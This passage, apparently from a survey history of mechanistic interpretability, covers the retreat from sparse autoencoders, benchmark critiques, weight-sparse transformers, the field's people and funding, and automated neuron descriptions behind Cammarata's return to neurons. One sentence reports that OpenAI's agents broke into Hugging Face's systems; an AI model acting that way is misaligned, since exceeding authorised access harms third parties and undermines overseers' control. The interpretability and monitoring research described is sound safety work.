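Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability, though they did not call it useless. In their view, if it were a big step forward, it should not have taken so long to find tasks where it beat the alternatives.

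In a discussion of the announcement, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing doesn't test whether a decomposition is good. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not improve a probe, because harmful intent, as the dataset's creators defined it, might not depend on only a few of them. He would conclude more broadly from such results that people need interpretability for fewer tasks than researchers had assumed.

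Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason for the decision. Other practical tests had also failed, flaws such as absorption had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Marks's objection also applies only partly to the probe on reconstructions, which could combine directions in any way and still did worse because information was missing.

Both sides agreed that SAE features can help people find things they were not looking for. While preparing its data, Google DeepMind's team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data before running the comparison, and the correction probably made the ordinary probe look better. A 2025 paper by Peng,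 Movva and colleagues recommends this use of SAEs in its title, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

Simpler methods are catching up with sparse features here too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults in datasets by reading the texts that scored highest on an ordinary probe. According to Marks, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei described. Marks sees more promise for sparse features where people can't get labelled examples of what they want to remove. He and his colleagues had used SAE features, and no labelled examples of gender, to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed, but Marks's general argument doesn't depend on it.

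### What the benchmarks measured by 2026

Researchers kept developing new variants of sparse autoencoders and comparing them on SAEBench, a shared collection of tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) still used probing tasks and a test of how well features separate different facts about the same thing. By then, other researchers had begun to evaluate the tests themselves.

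*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data, for which the true features are known. Three of four leading autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. On real models, the paper left either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained only the rest. These autoencoders did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones when probes could use five features.

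*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a completely random one that had about as many active features per token. The trained dictionary did clearly better on all six tests in SAEBench, but the random one still scored about 0.74 on two of the probing tests. Someone who did not know it was random could have mistaken it for a weak but meaningful autoencoder.

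Averaging interpretability scores over features can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe a dictionary in which most features each represent one specific pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features are always active and account for nearly all the reconstruction. The average feature would be easy to interpret, but the features active on any given token would mostly be the uninterpretable ones. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

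### Features with several dimensions

Some of these faults may come from assuming that a feature is a single direction. The network that learned modular addition represented numbers as points on a circle, which requires two dimensions. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama.

A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle only by placing separate directions around it. If a model arranged the twelve months in a circle, the autoencoder might learn twelve features, with nothing to show that March lies between February and April. If points filled the whole circle, no single set of directions would be correct, because rotating the set would work just as well. Paulo and Belrose mention this as a possible reason why training with different random seeds gives different features. To recover the circle, researchers would have to search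 for groups of directions that belong together, which is harder than searching for one direction at a time. Researchers don't yet know how many features of this kind a language model has.

### Taking apart the weights

Lee Sharkey's group, which had been the first to focus on sparse autoencoders for interpretability, abandoned them for theoretical reasons, according to *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a newsletter post by agarriga. The group turned to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations:

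W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ.

Weight decomposition aims to split a network into simple parts, only a few of which it needs on any one input. Activations show what a network represents at a given moment, and the weights determine what it does next. A successful decomposition would therefore give researchers pieces of the computation itself, so they would not have to reconstruct it from a list of features, as they do with attribution graphs. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a similar idea to find circuits.

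### Training models with few connections

OpenAI returned to the idea of building a network that is easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections for researchers to follow.

Anthropic had earlier tried limiting the number of active neurons instead of the connections, but this left neurons polysemantic. OpenAI's team found that limiting the connections also made residual stream activations sparser.

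For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the researchers instead ablated only the circuit, a tiny part of the network, performance on the task collapsed. This second test adds to the one Wang and colleagues had called faithfulness by showing that the rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit.

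*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied individual weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's tests, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison.

Both results concern models that researchers trained for the purpose. The comparison of circuit sizes also holds the loss equal, so it doesn't show how much more compute a sparse model takes to train. To connect the approach to existing models, OpenAI's team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The bridged models still predict text well when layers from both are combined. If the translation is accurate enough, researchers could work out a computation in the sparse model and check it in the ordinary one, but they would again have to find out what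 the translation loses.

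## People, money and publishing

A few people worked on most of the methods described so far. Chris Olah, for example, helped write the first articles on circuits in image models, the theory of superposition and the early studies of SAE features. In a field this small, one group changing employers or a few volunteers burning out could delay much of the research.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

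Olah joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015 and later became a research scientist there. In 2018 he moved to OpenAI to lead its interpretability team. He left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic a year later.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) dates OpenAI's series of articles on circuits from March 2020 to April 2021, so the series continued after Olah had left. Researchers who had worked on it also moved to Anthropic, where the group turned from image models to language models and published its first long paper on transformers in December 2021.

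The eight months between the two series are the most visible sign of lost time, though weak evidence of it, because the group was learning how a different kind of network works and a paper of that length takes months of research anyway. The unfinished work may have been a larger loss, since the team's broadest survey of InceptionV1 had covered only the first five layers. The researchers also lost the use of gradient ascent, which can produce an image that excites a neuron by changing pixels in small steps. The method has no direct equivalent for text because one word can't gradually turn into another.

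The research might not have gone faster if the group had stayed with image models. Polysemantic neurons were more common in InceptionV1's later layers, so the survey would probably have become harder as it went on. The move to language models also led to the discovery of induction heads, and it let the group study the kind of system that AI companies would soon be selling to the public.

Slow progress can also drive people away, as it seems to have done with Cammarata, who later returned to the field at Goodfire. Such departures are partly a result of a slowdown, though they may also prolong it.

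### Why Distill stopped

Distill, the journal that had published OpenAI's series on circuits, went on hiatus in July 2021. It published machine-learning research as web articles with interactive diagrams. Its founding editors were Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, according to Y Combinator's *Distill*.

In an announcement drafted by Olah, Cammarata and two colleagues, the editors of Distill attributed the journal's pause to burnout and the demands of running it (Distill, 2021). They were volunteers with other jobs and had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. They found it hard to coach authors whose work they might then have to reject. Review had also become slower, and they were unsure whether it was still worth the delay to authors. They did not mention changes of employer.

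Few people could write this kind of article, and several of them were editors of the journal. The Distill team had expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as it grew (Distill, 2018). By 2021 critics were still complaining that the journal published too much by its own editors, and the team had held back several articles by editors that it considered valuable.

These unpublished articles are the clearest loss the editors describe, although they don't say whether any concerned interpretability. The pause probably didn't delay interpretability research much. The last article in the circuits series had appeared in April, the editors allowed existing series to continue, and Anthropic's group began publishing on its own website within months. The editors also expected the pause to free their energy for new projects.

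Researchers elsewhere may have lost more, because Distill's editors considered feedback and mentoring its largest function. According to Distill, the editors announced a one-year pause that they might extend, and the hiatus is now indefinite. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes the journal as having no successor.

### Two communities studying language models

When Anthropic's group turned to language models in 2021, academic researchers had been studying the internals of such models for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in this older community, trace its early papers to 2016. Its first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, gave interpretability its own track.

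The newer community took little notice of this work, partly because its own research had started with images. Many machine-learning researchers treated language as an application and image recognition as the core subject. At one leading machine-learning conference in 2020, papers citing the main computer-vision conference outnumbered those citing any ACL conference by more than three to one. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability research on images. The distinction made less sense for language models, because academics were already studying the neurons, attention heads and internal representations of these models.

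Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were often worried that language models could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that as this community grew, "mechanistic" came to have four meanings:

1. In the narrow technical sense, it describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
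2. In the broad technical sense, it describes any research on a network's internals, including its weights and activations.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it describes any research by members of the newer community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it describes all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The table applies these meanings to three invented studies.

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
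|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic language researchers ablate an attention head and find that it causes a grammatical behavior | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI safety researcher labels SAE features by reading the text that activates them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academic language researchers make a saliency map for a text classifier | No | No | No | Yes |

People often gave a definition that sounded like the first or second meaning but used the third. In his 2022 guide to the field, for example, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique, a study of how to edit facts stored in a model. He wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

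Academics later adopted the label "mechanistic" too, partly because students and funders were interested in it. This makes the field's growth hard to measure by counting papers that use the label, since the count would rise whenever an academic group adopted it, even if the group's research stayed the same.

### Results that researchers found twice

The split led to repeated work and misplaced credit. In his guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two academic groups had used it in 2020. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their internal representations failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that work included direct precedents and better baselines. Such gaps were likely because popular tutorials often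 began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

Ignoring a warning can waste more time than repeating a discovery. In 2018 and 2019, academics found that probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones unless the experiments were carefully designed. Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025. The academics had also criticized probing studies for lacking proper baselines, and a lack of strong baselines later misled researchers who tested SAEs as probes.

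With better contact between the communities, researchers might have run these comparisons sooner. But the newer community had some awareness of the danger. As early as 2023, Anthropic's team had compared its SAE features with features from a network with shuffled weights, and the test came out well in that small model. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not estimate how much time researchers lost to the repetition, and most of their examples are individual complaints on social media.

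They also credit the newcomers with real discoveries. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. The newer community also brought in far more money, public interest and new researchers than academics had.

### Publishing without a journal

Until mid-2023, members of the newer community mostly shared their results on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it could help others build dangerous AI systems.

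Distill's editors argued in 2021 that authors who publish their own work don't have to fit a journal's scope or wait for overworked reviewers. These authors can also use interactive diagrams, which suit research with thousands of neurons to browse. The editors thought that colleagues often gave faster and more useful feedback informally than in official reviews. In the editors' experience, reviewers worked far harder when they felt that their review mattered and would count as a scientific contribution.

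Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* with comments and replications from other laboratories, and later arranged for Neel Nanda to replicate its first sparse autoencoder (SAE) study. This goes further than most journal review, since few journals ask reviewers to repeat an experiment. But the authors choose who comments on their work or replicates it, and they usually choose people they know.

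The editors listed several advantages of journals. Review can filter out weak papers, give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it, and make rival groups respond to one another's criticism. Anonymous review may also be fairer to people without connections. These benefits matter in a field split between academics and forum users. Many academics did not know about the forums, and forum users may have mistaken the academics' absence for a lack of interest. An academic reviewer could at least have pointed out missing references.

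The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that peer review would not have prevented the second disappointment. Cunningham and colleagues' paper appeared at a major peer-reviewed conference in 2024, when enthusiasm for the method was highest. Researchers found most of the method's weaknesses by running new experiments, which reviewers rarely do. Google DeepMind then announced its negative results informally, and researchers from two companies debated them in public.

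For studies of closed models such as Claude, where a paper appears matters less than who has access to the model.

Researchers still often self-published after the communities began to mix. Cammarata made his case for readable neurons in a 26,000-word blog post in October 2026. By October 19, according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review was reporting both praise and skepticism from researchers. Few journals could have arranged a first review that quickly, though the measurements would still need to be repeated.

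### What made it easier to take part

Researchers need to read and change a model's activations, which was awkward with software designed only to train or run models. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Nanda created, made this much simpler. It loads many open-weight models in a common format and lets researchers save or replace an activation at almost any point with a few lines of code. They could then repeat a basic patching experiment on GPT-2 small without writing all the supporting code themselves.

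The library would have been little use without open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Mary-and-John study examined GPT-2, and many later tests of sparse autoencoders used the Pythia and Gemma 2 families. Open weights let outsiders challenge results as well as extend them, as when researchers replaced Pythia's weights with random numbers.

Besides Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, researchers could download dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3 8B from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 works from 2024 that followed up Anthropic's first SAE results, several of them from outside the large companies. But convenient tools also encourage people to study the same few models with the same method, so a flaw in that method, such as absorption, affects many projects at once.

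A fully open model also comes with its training data, which allows research that isn't possible with open weights alone. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, described how Goodfire had used the institute's open data and training tools to trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples.

Training programs brought in people with no background in the field. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for interpretability researchers from outside machine learning. They also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. This support depended partly on the belief that interpretability would make AI less dangerous, and Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of the funding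 could disappear if AI safety researchers lost confidence in that belief.

### Investors arrive

By 2025 investors were also backing companies that planned to sell interpretability. Goodfire raised $50 million that April, less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic also invested, which Amodei said reflected a belief that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

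Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire, or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news site's summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another startup.

Goodfire's $50M funding round came a month after Google DeepMind had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Announcing our $50M Series A* still listed the method among the achievements of Goodfire's researchers. Investors may have been betting on the team or on methods that did not exist yet, so the amount they invested doesn't measure what researchers had found.

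In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for finding out what a model has learned, changing its behavior and monitoring it in use. The company says it used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations, which are false statements the model presents as fact. It also says it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model.

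If these results hold up, they are evidence that interpretability can be useful even when researchers understand only a small part of a network. But they are a company's claims in a funding announcement, and the reported halving of hallucinations would be more informative if it were compared with the best result from ordinary training.

The money came too late to explain the recovery of 2023, which began with Sharkey's small group and researchers at Anthropic. It could affect the later pace by paying for engineers and computing power. The same announcement links to a February 2026 article on the infrastructure Goodfire built to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model, a job most university groups could not do.

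### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would work inside the company. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test AI models for safety risks. OpenAI had been under pressure since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

During the summer, OpenAI had also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* and IT之家's summary of it. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling its technology to several AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work,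 according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire says its researchers will have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems". They will use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, investigate unwanted behavior and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. This could remove one of the main limits on outside research, the lack of access to the most capable models. It could also let researchers see how a problem develops during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

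It is less certain how much the rest of the field will learn. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Apollo, by contrast, has committed to two public reports that will include its methods and limitations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

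Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four and questions what "deep access" means. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is based on the companies' own wording.

Goodfire sells interpretability to AI developers, so it benefits commercially if they believe that networks are readable and that its tools can fix them. Cammarata, who claims that most neurons have one main meaning, works at Goodfire and so shares this interest. Anthropic has an interest too, since it uses its interpretability research to support its reputation for safety.

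A company can choose which customer projects to describe, and outsiders rarely learn about the ones that failed. Results on open models are easier to trust because people without a commercial interest can repeat them. A commercial interest does not make a result wrong, though, and companies do publish unfavorable results, as Anthropic did when it reported how often attribution graphs failed.

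## Automated neuron descriptions and the return to neurons, 2023 to 2026

Cammarata's claim depends on software that describes neurons far faster than people can. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and at ten minutes each, describing them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write the descriptions instead. Their paper, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, also introduced a way to score the descriptions, and those for nearly all of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored badly. A more capable version of this software later produced much of the evidence for going back to neurons.

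### Scoring a description by its predictions

The 2023 method has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large amount of text and collect passages that activate a neuron strongly, along with its activation on every token.
2. Show some of these passages to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.
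4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²],

where aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose GPT-4 describes each of two neurons as responding to cats. The numbers in the table are invented.

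| Token | Prediction from "cats" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Neuron 1 scores 0.97 and neuron 2 scores 0.61. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the predictions capture, which is 94% for neuron 1 and 38% for neuron 2. The 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL counts neurons whose descriptions captured at least about half of the variation, so only neuron 1 would count. Cammarata calls this the project's "most generous measure".

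A low score has several possible causes. Neuron 2 may have two unrelated meanings, or cats and cars may share something that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 could also write a good description and then predict badly from it. The 1.7% figure therefore depended on both GPT-4's skill and how readable the neurons were, although people tended to take it as a fact about the neurons alone.

When researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they kept using automated descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline for describing SAE features, with five new ways to score the descriptions. Its premise is that neurons usually have no simple interpretation, while an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to read. By late 2025 there was enough of this work for a survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*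 (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), which covers descriptions of attention heads as well as neurons and learned features.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

In the 2023 method, GPT-4 wrote its description of a neuron from a fixed set of passages and could not get more evidence if two explanations fit those passages. A research agent, which is a language model that can run code and choose its next step, can propose an explanation, write text that could disprove it, run the network on that text and revise the explanation.

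If a neuron fires for river banks and savings banks, an agent can test it with "the shore of the river", "the credit union" and "the plane banked left". If only the last one activates the neuron, it probably just detects the word "bank". Reading more ordinary text might never show whether the neuron responds to the word or to its meanings, because people rarely write sentences that would distinguish the two.

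Writing and testing passages also partly replaces gradient ascent, which researchers had used to produce images that excite a neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that text written from their neuron descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Agents can also write more than one description. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the passages that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture,

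D = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_K,

where each group activates the neuron because of a different concept. Several agents work together to separate the groups and describe each one. A monosemantic neuron has K = 1. With a single short description, a neuron with two clear meanings could score about as badly as one that made no sense at all. Separate descriptions let researchers tell these cases apart, and a neuron with two known meanings is much less of an obstacle.

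All of these methods start from what makes a neuron fire, but automation can also test how a neuron affects the output. The website *Neuron Persona Library* documents a 2026 experiment that raised and then lowered the activation of each of a language model's 442,368 neurons, one at a time, and recorded the model's reply to "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. These changes can push a neuron's activation beyond its normal range, so the replies show what effects single neurons can have, which may differ from their usual effects.

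### Circuits made of neurons

The return to neurons began before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". They mean that a circuit of neurons needs no more parts than one of SAE features. They built a method for tracing circuits through neurons from end to end.

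Many researchers had expected circuits made of neurons to be far larger than circuits made of features, since each feature might be spread over hundreds of neurons. Because neurons are part of the model itself, researchers who use them also don't have to train a second network or explain its reconstruction error.

However, a small circuit can consist of neurons that nobody understands. Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many SAE features a circuit needs. Cammarata made a separate claim in October 2026, that people can say what each neuron does.

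### What the cat-and-car neuron detects

Cammarata's essay reexamines the example that did most to popularize superposition, a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had long thought it responded to a mixture of unrelated things. He now thinks it detects a V shape, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he said he saw this in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours.

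An explanation found that quickly could be a coincidence, so the neuron's other responses matter. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. HeadTopics adds the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times adds pool tables, which have pointed corners, and says that a Doberman's face and a snail's shell do not excite the neuron. The description "V shapes" predicts the response to pool tables and the difference between a fox and a Doberman, which "cats and cars" would not have predicted.

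This is good evidence that the cats and cars have something in common. It is less certain that a V shape is the whole explanation, because the neuron also fires for cat legs, which are a less obvious fit. Olah and colleagues provided a demanding standard for comparison by testing the curve detectors in the same network in seven ways, including setting the weights by hand from their explanation.

In an October 30 revision, reported by HeadTopics, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. This makes the claim easier to defend but also more limited, because the neuron's signal alone still doesn't distinguish a cat from a car for the later neurons that receive it. Researchers would approach the neuron differently, though, because the shared shape gives them a reason for the combination and a way to guess what else the neuron might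 detect.

### The missing reader

The second piece of evidence was the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. According to the superposition account, the network stored "car" there to save space, and later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should read that combination, but Cammarata says none does.

He now calls the circuit an example of ordinary generalization. According to *I Can See Everything*, he found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect one pose in cars, dogs and other objects. If a neuron detects a pose that dogs and cars share, it makes sense for a car detector to feed into it, even if most of the pictures that activate it show dogs. Someone who labels neurons with nouns would call it a dog neuron and find the connection to cars mysterious.

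Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he and Olah published, that he never saw another, and that he knows of none found by anyone else. The field had generalized from a single case. His correction removes that case but doesn't affect the toy-model results, which showed that training can produce superposition under suitable conditions. It also can't show that superposition is absent from other networks, particularly language models, where the features are different and far more numerous.

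### InceptionV1 with a different architecture

A third argument concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons. He kept the network's size and training data the same but applied architectural improvements developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn, and he now judges 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He thinks the original design made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made their neurons seem even harder to interpret.

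The comparison is informative because so little else changed. If the network had mixed its features because it had too few neurons for them, a network with the same number of neurons should have mixed them about as much. The new architecture may have given the network somewhere else to put the information, but the last layer evidently did not have to be unreadable at that width.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will combine more unrelated things in each neuron, but he reports that their neurons became coarser instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is a stronger argument than the new reading of the cat-and-car neuron because it tests a prediction specific enough to fail. But the networks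 all belong to one family of image models, and the findings rely on Cammarata's judgment of what is legible.

### How a neuron can branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to cases related to the one it first detected, then to cases related to those. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between the letter pair and the phrase.

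The idea comes from a short passage in the 2021 paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons, which Cammarata co-wrote. He had not watched neurons change during training then, but he has since, and he reports the same pattern everywhere he has looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, its deep layers still came out messy, but even the least readable neurons he could find had spread into neighboring subjects.

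If superposition explains why a neuron has several meanings, the network combined those features merely because they rarely occur together. Many other combinations would have worked equally well, so knowing one meaning gives a researcher almost no help in finding the next. Recursive generalization instead predicts that each new meaning should be linked to an earlier one, which would let a researcher start from the strongest activations and work outwards.

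People are very good at finding links, which weakens this explanation. Someone will connect a cat and a car by a V shape, and someone could probably connect almost any other pair. Watching a neuron develop helps, because the order of the stages limits which explanations fit. A blinded test would help more. Judges could try to link the real meanings of one neuron, and also meanings drawn at random from different neurons, without knowing which set was which. If they found convincing links about as often in both, the links would be little evidence for the explanation.

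Some of Cammarata's examples would do well in such a test because they leave little to interpretation and are less likely than loose associations to be coincidences. *I Can See Everything* quotes him on a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings in web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the strings and found words containing "pr".

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

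Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, to see how common readable neurons are. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons described so far output zero or a positive number, but those in many recent language models multiply two sums:

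a = SiLU(g) × u.

Here g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g works as a gate on u. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. If g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only about −0.3. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is the activation and w is a fixed direction. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and they may occur in response to quite different things.

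Counting poles makes sense for such neurons, but it can overstate the share of neurons that are readable. If 90% of poles had one main role and a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main role at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two roles, one for each sign.

The percentage also depends on how weak an activation one considers. One neuron fires most strongly for the *Titanic*, and more weakly for other voyages and for steam engines of the period. Another responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to people around him and to MAGA hats. Cammarata accepts these weaker responses as offshoots. He says the percentage also depends on what one regards as "one thing", for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one.

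Faulty tools can have the opposite effect, making a neuron look like an arbitrary mixture when it isn't. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things until Cammarata found that it often fires when "boat" is about to come next. His tool had missed this because it covered only earlier text. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He considers any such number a rough guide and says he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it.

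### Three tests of whether neurons are usable

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, appeared on November 10. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token.

The researchers first tested whether a model depends on many weak activations or a few strong ones. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

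This experiment weakens a common criticism of neuron labels, that they fit only the strongest examples, because it suggests that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence. Tigges and colleagues place most of that influence above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd. But the neurons that matter change from token to token, so the model can't do without 92.2% of its neurons. Averaging the loss over ordinary text can also hide weak activations that matter in rare cases.

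The researchers next looked at what each neuron does within circuits. For different passages, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and how later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Two passages about different subjects can fall into the same mode if the model uses the neuron in the same way for both, so the test depends less on human ideas about which subjects belong together. This makes it a more objective definition of a single job than Cammarata's, although someone still has to decide how similar two cases must be to share a mode.

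Finally, agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers measured how well other models could use it. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "ships" will separate passages about ships from most other text even if the neuron responds only to ships that sank.

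Accuracy is also less informative when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. Of 10,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 16% of its picks would be right.

A harder test was to replace the neuron with its description. The researchers ablated a neuron, had a model predict its activation token by token from the description, and put the predictions in its place. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Some of the damage could not be repaired, so if ablation did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, the predictions would repair about 5.8. This is much better evidence than a list of matching passages, because wrong predictions make the model containing the neuron perform worse.

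Tigges and colleagues make a more modest claim than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay. They write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and argue that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions that fit in a short description. Such a description may be enough for someone who wants to trace a circuit.

### Reading what a neuron writes

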